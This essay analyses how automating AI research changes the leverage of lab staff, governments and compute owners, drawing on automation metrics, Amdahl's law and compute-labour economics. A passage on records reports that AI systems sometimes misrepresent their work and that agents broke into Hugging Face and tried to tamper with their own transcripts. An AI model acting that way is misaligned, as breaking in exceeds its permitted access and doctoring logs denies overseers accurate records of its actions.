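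Diagnosing a failed training run takes similar experience. The only symptom may be that the model learns more slowly than expected, and the cause could be a programming error, bad data, a poor setting or a faulty chip. An experienced researcher knows which to suspect first. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

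Mixing data means deciding how much code, mathematics, ordinary web text and other material a model learns from, and in what order. The final recipe may fit on a page, but it leaves out the mixtures that failed and why they were rejected. The staff could record most of that if asked.

Running very large clusters is closest to the laser case. Among many thousands of chips, some are always breaking, and engineers learn how particular machines and networks behave. A government that moved the same software to another data centre would have to learn much of this again.

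### Three routes out of people's heads

#### Logs and code

A researcher who abandons an experiment may tell only a couple of colleagues. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task by issuing commands and reading the results, works in text that the company can keep. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for letting colleagues' AI assistants search one another's memories, says such records capture decisions, the reasons for them and lessons from past failures without anyone having to write them up. But it claims to capture only "residues" of tacit knowledge, the part that emerges while people work with an AI system.

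A record is of little use to somebody who doesn't know what to look for, as visitors to the laser laboratories discovered. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes a partial remedy for software, which gathers a project's unwritten rules from development work and attaches them to a map of the dependencies between pieces of code. When an agent works on one of those pieces, it automatically receives the relevant rule, even if it didn't know to look for it.

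People are also writing more down. According to *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), developers have to spell out what a good solution looks like, often for the first time, to get good work from an AI system. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) proposes packaging an organisation's practices as "skills", sets of instructions that agents can use directly, because agents cannot pick them up by talking to colleagues.

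These records aren't fully reliable. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes misrepresent their work, and that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 also tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Even an accurate log records only what the agent did and leaves out what an expert watching it would have noticed.

#### Training on the company's own work

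An AI model can learn skills that nobody has described. If it is trained on records of thousands of training runs, including how researchers responded and how each run ended, it can pick up these skills as an apprentice would. AI companies already have these records, and much of the work has measurable results.

*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises both sides of the dispute over whether a model can hold tacit knowledge. Budding argues that language models can acquire it, in the sense that they develop internal structures that have meaning and systematically affect what they do. Collins and Thorne reply that scientists decide which papers to take seriously by talking in small, closed groups of experts, which language models cannot currently join. They attribute much of the models' apparent progress to people writing down more of what they say to one another.

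Whether AI systems can do the work matters more for the balance of power than whether their ability counts as knowledge. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that, in some situations, AI systems already outperform human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed. This is a narrow form of the research taste that laboratories pay so much for. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) accepts that present training methods capture some tacit knowledge but predicts that the remaining gaps will hold systems back on frontier tasks. It suggests methods closer to apprenticeship, in which a system learns by imitating experts and getting feedback from them.

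#### The working arrangement

An automated laboratory would also need to organise its agents. Some might propose experiments while others write code or check results, all using shared tools and memory. Schiestle and Imbrie (2025), in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, call a model combined with such components a compound AI system, and point out that it can do things the model alone cannot. Some of the laboratory's know-how is therefore in how the system is set up, including which agent checks which, how often it repeats a test and when it stops.

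Much of this know-how is in configuration files, which are as easy to copy as any others. Developers can also train know-how that was once spread across a system into the weights of a single model. Schiestle and Imbrie give the example of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, merged the two. Similarly, users found that models answered better when asked to reason step by step, and OpenAI later trained this habit into its o1 model.

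### Three copies

Suppose a government obtains a copy of a laboratory's work and has plenty of chips of its own, but none of the laboratory's people.

In the simplest case, the government copies only the model's weights. Once its engineers have the model running, it can use the model but can't make the next one, like the laboratory that bought a finished laser. If the model is one of today's, the government has gained a very good assistant but still needs researchers. If the model is a full automated researcher, the government has gained the researchers too, in as many copies as its chips can run. The Soviet team never had this, because a spy's diagram could not answer questions or do experiments.

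Even so, the government's copies would begin as newcomers, knowing what they had learned in training but not the laboratory's latest discoveries. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) describes a mild version of this problem. Developers working on large, mature projects complained that the AI tools of the time did not know things that everyone on the project knew, such as why an odd-looking line of code had to stay. One compared the AI to a new contributor. The government's copies would have to rebuild the training software, collect the data and create new test environments before they could train a successor.

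In the second case the government also gets the code and logs. Its AI researchers can read what the laboratory tried, avoid the known failures and attempt to repeat the last successful training run. They would still need the training data, which is a separate and much larger copying job, and they would have to adapt software written for another cluster. Something that nobody logged might also matter. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work and gave up. AI researchers could search for the missing factor faster than that group, but if the fault appeared only at full scale, each attempt might take three months. With a fully automated researcher, the total delay would probably be months rather than years, though nobody has tried it.

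In the third case the government gets the whole running system, including the agents' memories, their tools and the experiments in progress. Copying all of this to another site would be difficult because the agents depend on particular hardware and outside services, so a government would more likely take control of the original. At today's level of automation, it would then have many agents but still need someone to set their priorities. If AI did all of the laboratory's research, the work could continue the next morning. The government would also avoid the problem that stolen weights soon go out of date, since a running system trains its own replacements.

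The more of the research a model can do, the less a government needs to seize besides the model itself.

### New skills, fast followers and judgement

Running thousands of AI agents is a skill people learn by practice. They find out which agents to trust with which tasks, how to divide up a problem and when a good result is suspicious. Most of this isn't written down, and the laser builders' experience suggests that some operators won't know why their own methods work. Automation may therefore create new tacit know-how while AI systems take over the old. Chan and colleagues also warn that humans who are less involved in AI research could lose the expertise to find and fix its problems.

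This would preserve some of the staff's leverage, but for fewer people. A government that could not keep a thousand researchers might well be able to keep fifty operators by paying them generously or promising to leave them alone. Agents may also learn to manage other agents, and the operators' records would be good material for training them.

Another objection is that know-how spreads too quickly to provide much leverage. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives some examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several other laboratories produced reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. Researchers change jobs and gossip, and knowing that something is possible encourages rivals to work on it.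 Hiroshima, for example, convinced the Soviet government that an all-out atomic bomb programme was worthwhile.

However, the teams that followed so quickly were already skilled, so they were more like a laboratory that had built other lasers than like a government department. They also still had a lot to work out for themselves. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could copy what others had learned.

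Followers can also learn from a stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation. When DeepSeek used its R1 model to teach smaller ones this way, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent on a test of difficult science questions and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent, compared with R1's 71.5 percent. Epoch AI thinks that distillation could close much of the gap caused by having less computing power, but that followers would still have to build their own environments in which models learn by trial and error. Distillation can pass on much of a model's ability but much less of its makers' know-how, unless the model has learned that too, and a laboratory can keep such a model for its own use.

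The remaining possibility is that AI agents will still lack the judgement of the best researchers. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) finds this in social science, where an AI system can produce a competent research plan but cannot tell whether the leading scholars would find the idea interesting or tired. AI research depends less on such opinions, because an experiment can often settle whether an idea works. But experiments at frontier scale are too expensive to run for every idea, so somebody still has to choose which ideas to test. If the judgement behind that choice depends on conversations among a few dozen people, as Collins and Thorne's argument implies, then copying the weights, the code and the logs would not capture it.

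A company can reduce this gap by recording its researchers' discussions and training AI systems on them, but the researchers may not want to help. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* raises the question of why developers would teach systems that might replace them. Its answer is that writing knowledge down also benefits the developers and their teams. That may not persuade someone whose bargaining power depends on being irreplaceable. The physicists Collins studied protected their lead by answering only the questions that visitors thought to ask, and researchers could similarly limit what they share with the systems that learn from them.

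## How much AI research is automated, and what the remaining human tasks are worth

The erosion thesis depends on AI systems doing all of the research, or so much of it that losing the remaining staff would make little difference. If AI systems do most of the research but not all, the people who do the rest could have more leverage than researchers have today. It therefore matters how close AI companies are to full automation, and nearly everything outsiders know about this comes from the companies.

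### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the best-known figure, that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. Before Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts only lines that reach production and that it can trace to Claude. Its leaders have also given an estimate of 90 percent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

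The share of code written by AI doesn't measure the share of research it has automated, because a person may have decided what the code should do. Nor does more code mean proportionally more progress. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When the company polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic suspected that the true gain was somewhat smaller, partly because METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In its review of an Anthropic risk report from February, METR (2026) objected to a staff survey on similar grounds. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about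 the overall level of risk because of its sample size, question design and framing.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers regularly publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents and how they divide their compute. To measure research work more directly, the company built an R&D Automation Index on a scale that Epoch AI had developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

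Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which cites the company's post. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Other accounts describe a similar rise from slightly different starting points. Chan and colleagues put the share at 1 percent in March, and Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes it as effectively nothing at the start of the year.

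When Claude "leads" work at AL4, a person still gives the instruction, so Claude could lead a quarter of the work without having chosen any of it. The figures imply that people were closely directing Claude in at least 64 percent of the work (90 minus 26). At AL5, an AI system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use. Staff would lose their leverage only around that level, and Anthropic did not find AL5 in any area it measured.

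The index is also a prototype. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic built it from Slack messages and other work records, and acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI-generated work is risky. The choice of weights could also matter a great deal. A decision about which approach to pursue might take only an afternoon and a handful of messages, even if months of other work depend on it.

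### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced person a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) explains that this system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI still intends people to supervise it.

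By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent running, so the figure measures the agents' running time rather than their output. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to about $150,000 for the median researcher and $1.75 million for the top tenth.

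The agents still needed a lot of help. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, so agents must have completed fewer than half of all tasks of that length without help. Four to eight hours is also short compared with the "few days" in OpenAI's definition of an intern.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by kind of work. Agents did more of every kind in August than in January, including monitoring training runs and giving technical help, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output. That doesn't show that people still do most of the planning, because a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out, and planning would be a small fraction even if agents did all of it. OpenAI's direct description of its practice is more useful. The company says people set the research priorities, judge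 which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

Some employees have already become less necessary. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its office hours because researchers were asking coding agents instead. The team moved on to improving other systems, so its members may all have kept their jobs, but they could no longer delay their colleagues' research by being unavailable.

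### Work with a score and work without one

AI systems do best when somebody has set a goal and a way to measure success. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that real training runs would not speed up by as much.

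Anthropic also gave a group of agents a longer project, which was to study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. It measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring system, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

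Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, independently tested AI agents on research questions without giving them a score to optimize. The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents could not simply look up the answers. The agents were given each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and the researchers who wrote each paper graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

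The two results are compatible because Anthropic's agents could see after each experiment whether they had come closer to the goal, whereas agents with an open question had to work out what would count as an answer. Much of AI development resembles Anthropic's task, because developers can measure whether a new training method improves a model's scores. This is a reason to expect AI systems to automate a larger share of AI development than of science in general.

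Two papers are a small sample, though, and the graders may have favoured approaches like their own. Developers have also released stronger models since July. More importantly, the agents worked alone, whereas a researcher at a laboratory could have redirected them after a day. The study by Kirgis and colleagues is therefore good evidence that agents could not yet replace a researcher, but it doesn't measure how much they speed one up.

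Anthropic has separately tested its models' judgement on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful turn while working with Claude. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It judged the suggestion better 51 percent of the time for Anthropic's best model in November 2025 and 64 percent of the time for its best model in April 2026. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

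Experts disagree about where this leads. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* records no consensus on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. Some observers think full automation is on the way, while others regard AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. CSET warned that new data might not settle the disagreement, because the experts made different assumptions about how AI research works. The workshop took place before most of the evidence above existed, but the warning still seems right. Anthropic's 26 percent figure, for example, is consistent both with the start of a steep climb and with Claude having taken over only the easiest quarter of the work.

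Chan and colleagues expect AI systems to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and think full automation in that time is a serious possibility. They also acknowledge that nobody has empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or how much those tasks would slow the rest. These two unknowns matter more for the balance of power between companies and states than the overall percentage of research that AI automates.

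### Ten steps

Suppose a research project has ten steps, and each takes people ten days, so the project takes 100 days. AI systems then learn to do nine of the steps 100 times faster. Those nine steps now take 0.9 days in total, but people still need ten days for the tenth, so the project takes 10.9 days. It runs about 9.2 times faster than before, and the human step takes up about 92 percent of the time.

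Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the original work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here *p* is 0.9 and *s* is 100. Even if the nine steps took no time, the project would run only ten times faster, because the tenth step would still take ten days.

The table shows what happens as AI systems take over more steps. The last column gives the number of projects a laboratory would lose if everyone doing the human steps stopped work for 30 days.

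| Steps done by AI | Days per project | Speed compared with the start | Human share of the time | Projects lost in a 30-day walkout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1× | 100% | 0.3 |
| 5 | 50.5 | 2.0× | 99% | 0.6 |
| 9 | 10.9 | 9.2× | 92% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 100× | 0% | 0 |

A walkout stops the research completely in each of the first three rows, but the laboratory loses more projects when the research is faster. With nine steps automated, it loses about nine times as many projects as it would have at the start, even though far fewer people need to walk out to cause the loss. Once AI does the tenth step too, the laboratory loses no projects in a walkout.

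Skill at the remaining step also becomes more valuable. Imagine a researcher with unusually good judgement who can do the tenth step in five days instead of ten. Before automation, she would shorten the project from 100 days to 95, a saving of 5 percent. With the other nine steps automated, she would shorten it from 10.9 days to 5.9, a saving of 46 percent. An employer should be willing to pay much more for her after automation, even though her abilities haven't changed.

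The earlier bargaining example gives a similar result. Before automation, the project was worth 100 if the staff and the asset holder worked together, and a walkout cost the asset holder 35. Suppose that automating nine steps only doubles the project's value to 200, and that the asset holder could still get 10 alone and the staff 20. Cooperation then adds 170 instead of 70, and a walkout costs the asset holder half of that, or 85. If AI does everything, the asset holder can get the full value alone and has no reason to bargain with the staff.

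The leverage of a laboratory's research staff may rise as AI takes over most of the research, then collapse once AI does all of it and the laboratory no longer needs researchers. Before that point, the laboratory depends more than ever on the people who do the remaining work, and a government that took it over would depend on them too.

Anthropic thinks it is probably heading for a period in which AI does much of the development but people still set directions and judge results. Human review has already begun to delay other work at the company, because staff could not keep up with the growing amount of code Claude wrote.

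### Why the tenth step might not protect anyone

The example assumes that every project needs the human step, but trial and error can sometimes replace judgement. If a researcher's contribution is to pick the most promising of 20 ideas, a laboratory with fast and cheap agents might test all 20 instead. Anthropic similarly argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that major new ideas arrive years apart. But at frontier scale, experiments are too expensive for trial and error to replace judgement.

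AI can also shorten a human task without fully automating it. A researcher who spends ten days reading results and deciding what to do next might need only two if an agent summarises the results and suggests options. The laboratory would still need a person for this work, but one person could do it for five times as many projects.

Employers also have the strongest reason to automate whichever step is holding them up. When code review became a bottleneck, Anthropic introduced an automated reviewer to check every proposed change. It found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People whose work becomes a bottleneck can bargain for more money, but their employer will also try harder to replace them.

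A task can also be necessary without giving much power to the person who does it. If thousands of engineers could review Anthropic's code after a few weeks of training, a reviewer who threatened to quit could do little more than delay the work. Researchers gain leverage from a remaining task only if few other people can do it. Choosing which large experiments to run may be such a task, since people develop that judgement through years of experience at frontier laboratories. Formal approval is not, because if the law required a qualified person to sign off each training run, the government could appoint its own.

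The 800 people who improve known methods in Hyperdimensional's imagined laboratory would therefore lose most of their individual leverage as agents took over their work, while some of the 200 who look for new methods would gain leverage. Average leverage across the whole staff would not show this difference. Salaries might not show it either, because a laboratory might keep paying people for their loyalty, or to keep them away from rivals, after it no longer needed their work.

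### When only a few people are left

Even if the remaining people are scarce, a government might find a small group easier to deal with than the thousands of researchers that Chan and colleagues say frontier companies now employ. As the group shrinks, it becomes easier in some ways to hire, replace or coerce its members.

Hiring is the easiest option to price. Paying 50 people $10 million each a year would cost $500 million, less than a twentieth of the at least $11 billion a year that Anthropic has promised Amazon for computing. Federal salary limits would prevent the government from paying them directly, but a contractor could. Money may not persuade people who are already rich or who object to what the government wants, but a few might accept, and that might be enough.

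The number needed depends on how much their skills overlap. If any five of the 50 could direct the research, the government would need to persuade only five, and the other 45 would have little leverage. If each of the 50 understood a different part of the system, a single refusal could seriously disrupt the research. Laboratories have a reason to avoid that situation, since people also fall ill and join competitors. A sensible employer would make sure that several people could do each important job, which would also weaken its staff's position against the state.

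Replacements might come from people displaced by automation. If a laboratory no longer needed 800 of its technical staff, many people who had worked on frontier models would be looking for work, and a government could recruit some of them much more easily than it could today. Not all of them would have the judgement that the remaining step requires. Over time, fewer people might develop that judgement, because junior researchers learn it by running experiments, which agents would now run. The government would therefore have plenty of candidates in the first few years but might later find almost none outside the laboratories.

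Coercion is harder to assess. Officials can threaten 50 known people with prosecution or the loss of a visa more easily than they can threaten a thousand. Threats could make people come to work, but not necessarily work well, and the remaining work consists largely of judgements that an outsider cannot check. Models might partly solve this problem. If a model can look back over a session and identify where a person went wrong, as Anthropic's test of its researchers' choices suggests, an official could use a similar model to look for people who are deliberately choosing badly. But the model would need to see how the work turned out, and a bad choice about a three-month training run might not show until the run was over.

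A small group can also organise more easily. In 2023 OpenAI's staff had to gather 747 signatures over a few days to show the board that they were serious, whereas 50 people could agree on a common position in one meeting. Their threat would be more credible if each could see that the others meant it, but one person backing out would weaken it more than in a large group.

The objection applies strongly to ordinary employees but less to a group of experts who are hard to replace and agree with one another. If such a group exists, it might be able to stop the research for a time. Its power could also pass to a few executives who themselves become good at directing the agents. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that with far fewer researchers, decisions about dangerous systems could fall to a handful of people under few internal or external checks. In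 line with the erosion thesis, a government might find those people easier to pressure, but they would also have fewer colleagues to restrain them if they chose to defy the government.

Staff who expect their leverage to disappear have a reason to use it early, for example by demanding lasting limits on how the government can use the company's systems. A government that expects the same has a reason to delay a confrontation. Neither side knows how long this leverage will last. The share of work that Claude leads rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, but the last step could take much longer to automate than the nine before it.

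### Telling when the last step has gone

A government that planned to wait until researchers no longer mattered would need to know when that had happened. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics that could help. They include the number of researchers, how those researchers spend their time, compute costs as a share of research spending, and the actions that AI systems are allowed to take without human approval.

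Some obvious measures of research automation would be misleading, including the number of researchers a company employs and compute's share of its spending. Chan, Padarath and colleagues, citing the economists Gans and Goldfarb, expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes people more productive. The number of researchers could therefore stay high or even rise while AI takes over most of the tasks. Compute's share of spending could rise because of automation, but also because chips became more expensive or the company started a larger training run.

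Overall measures of automation can also miss the most important change. In the ten-step example, automating each step raises the automated share by ten percentage points. Automating the ninth step makes the research about twice as fast, but automating the tenth makes it about 11 times faster and ends the staff's leverage. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that companies could automate nearly every task and still depend on a single human activity, such as setting the direction of research.

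Asking who makes the important decisions would give more direct evidence. The same paper suggests surveying staff whenever a company launches a large training run, divides compute between teams or releases a model. The survey would ask whether AI supplied the options, analysed them or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. If people approved nearly every recommendation, and overruling the AI did not improve the results, their approval would probably have become a formality. The paper rates this information as highly sensitive because it could reveal a company's strategy.

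Companies would collect most of these figures themselves, and they have reasons to distort them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that companies might understate how much they have automated because they fear government intervention. They might also exaggerate it to attract customers or investors. Outside auditors could correct for both, but only if companies let them see the evidence and report what they find.

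METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first attempt at this, shows how hard it could be. METR examined non-public information from Anthropic and could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure what to make of it. Officials with legal powers might see more than METR could publish, but they would face the same uncertainty. If they seized a laboratory just before AI took over the last step of research, they would do so when its remaining researchers could do the most damage by leaving.

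## Whether compute becomes the scarce input, and who controls it

According to the erosion thesis, once AI systems do all of the research, power passes to whoever holds the compute. That follows only if compute is what limits research when copies of a model make labour plentiful, and if a state can control compute.

### What a hundred times more labour would produce

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a laboratory gains a thousand researchers but no more chips, the benefit depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Careful thinking may reduce the number of trial runs needed from ten to three. But if nobody can tell whether an idea works without trying it on a very large model, the new researchers will mostly wait for chips.

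Economists express this with a production function, a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. A common one is:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research output, K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight on compute. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). Compute and labour are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case adding much more of one helps little without more of the other.

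Suppose a is 0.5, K stays at 1, and L rises from 1 to 100. Output starts at 1 whatever the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98. Even unlimited labour could not raise it above 2. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5 and output rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

If each input earns what a little more of it would add, the formula also gives each input's share of the return. Compute's share is aK^ρ divided by the sum inside the brackets, which is 99 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 (0.5/0.505) and 9 percent at an elasticity of 2 (0.5/5.5). The table also includes an elasticity of 1, where the formula becomes √(KL).

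| Elasticity | Output when L = 10 | Output when L = 100 | Compute's share when L = 100 | Output when L = 100 and K falls to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 99% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | 50% | 7.07 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | 9% | 28.66 |

Someone who could take away half the experiment compute would have great leverage in the top row, where output halves, but little in the bottom row, where output falls by about 5 percent.

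Even with a 9 percent share, the owner of the chips earns more than at the start because output is much larger. Income from compute is 2.75 in the bottom row and 1.96 in the top row, up from 0.5 at the start in both cases.

The remaining 91 percent in the bottom row goes to labour. Human researchers would collect it as pay, but if AIs do the research, it goes to whoever runs them, which requires having chips and model weights. Whitfill and Wu, two economists whose estimates appear below, model the need for chips by counting AI labour as the number of copies that a laboratory's chips can run.

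Once AI does all the research, experiments (K) and thinking (L) both draw on the same stock of chips. The formula has constant returns to scale, so halving both inputs halves the output, however well thinking can replace experiments. A party that can switch off half of an automated laboratory's chips can therefore halve its research effort.

The elasticity still affects how much the quality of the model matters compared with the number of chips. A rival with ten times as many chips, but an older model that gets only a tenth as much useful research labour out of each, would have a K of 10 and the same L of 100 as the laboratory. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would produce 18.2 to the laboratory's 1.98, about nine times as much. At an elasticity of 2, it would produce 43.3 to the laboratory's 30.25, only 43 percent more. A state that could commandeer a lot of hardware but had only an outdated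 copy of the weights would do well in the first case and gain much less in the second.

The formula treats all research labour as interchangeable, so it assumes that AI can already do every research task. As long as a laboratory still needs people for one step in ten, running models on more chips cannot by itself raise L to 100.

### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from how laboratories responded as chips became cheaper relative to staff. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and for each estimated research compute per employee and the ratio of wages to the price of compute. Compute and labour are substitutes if laboratories use so much more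 compute when it gets cheaper that its share of spending rises.

Measured this way, the elasticity was 2.58. But researchers may need bigger experiments as models grow, so Whitfill and Wu also ran a version in which the input was the number of experiments a laboratory could run near the scale of its largest models. That version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour cannot replace large experiments at all.

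The results differ because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while the largest model comes to need 100 times as many calculations. An experiment of a fixed size then costs a tenth as much, but an experiment at the frontier costs ten times as much. The share of the laboratories' spending that went to staff fell over the years in the data. The laboratories could have been replacing people with cheap compute, or they could have been paying more for experiments they could not do without.

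Which reading is right depends on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models, which Chan and colleagues consider unsettled. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research might improve the methods. If it does, the elasticity isn't fixed, because a laboratory with abundant AI labour could use some of it to get more information out of small experiments.

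The data cannot settle the matter either. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Their statistical method allows for a wrong ratio if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed much over time, both estimates could be wrong. The problem is worse for the estimate based on frontier experiments, because a constant ratio implies that the number of these experiments a company could run never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

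The estimate of 2.58 is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, which seems generous, since 0.89 implies complements and the other two estimates imply substitutes. The estimates for frontier experiments stayed near or below zero in every check, but they all depend on the same assumed ratio.

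No later work has replaced these numbers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the findings inconclusive. It suggests that laboratories randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare what the teams achieve. Laboratories could save money by using AI labour in place of people, or save more by instead asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

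The elasticity of 0.61 in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes how well one research task can replace another, and the model leaves out experiment compute. Chips can still become scarce for another reason. As AI takes over more tasks, a fixed stock of chips is spread across more work, so each task gets less AI labour unless the software also becomes more efficient. A laboratory could therefore run short of compute even if its researchers needed few experiments.

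The evidence does not show that experiments will limit automated research. The erosion thesis does not require that they do, because an automated laboratory needs chips whatever the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments. The head-start thesis depends more on this elasticity. If experiments strongly complement labour, a company with a fixed number of chips gains little from multiplying its AI researchers, and its lead may grow slowly.

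### How laboratories use their chips

The way a laboratory divides its research budget can indicate how much each input contributes. Cunningham and colleagues show that, for a company that minimises its costs, an input's share of research spending equals the percentage by which output would rise with 1 percent more of that input. If such a company automated its research and spent nine times as much on experiments as on running AI researchers, 1 percent more experiments would raise output nine times as much as 1 percent more AI researchers.

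Public figures give only a partial picture of how AI companies divide compute between final training runs and other research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on research and development compute with the cost of the training runs that produced their released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, of which 9.6 percent went to those final runs. The shares were 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and models that the companies never released.

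These are shares of spending. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of calculations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, as researchers fix errors or wait for results. Even so, laboratories clearly spend heavily on finding out what works. Some of that spending might be waste that better researchers could avoid, in which case abundant AI labour would reduce the need for chips.

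Laboratories also use chips to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving its products in 2025, after giving research a larger share the year before. A laboratory in that position could roughly double its research compute by cutting off its customers, without acquiring more chips. It would lose most of its income, so it would do this only if it expected an enormous gain from the research or if somebody else, such as a government, was paying. A government could also order the change.

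Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much compute laboratories use to run AI systems that do research, so forecasters have had to guess. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will use 35 percent of its compute for research experiments and only 5 to 10 percent for running those systems. The forecasters evidently expected experiments to be the larger constraint, but their projection is not evidence that experiments will be.

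### Who owns the chips

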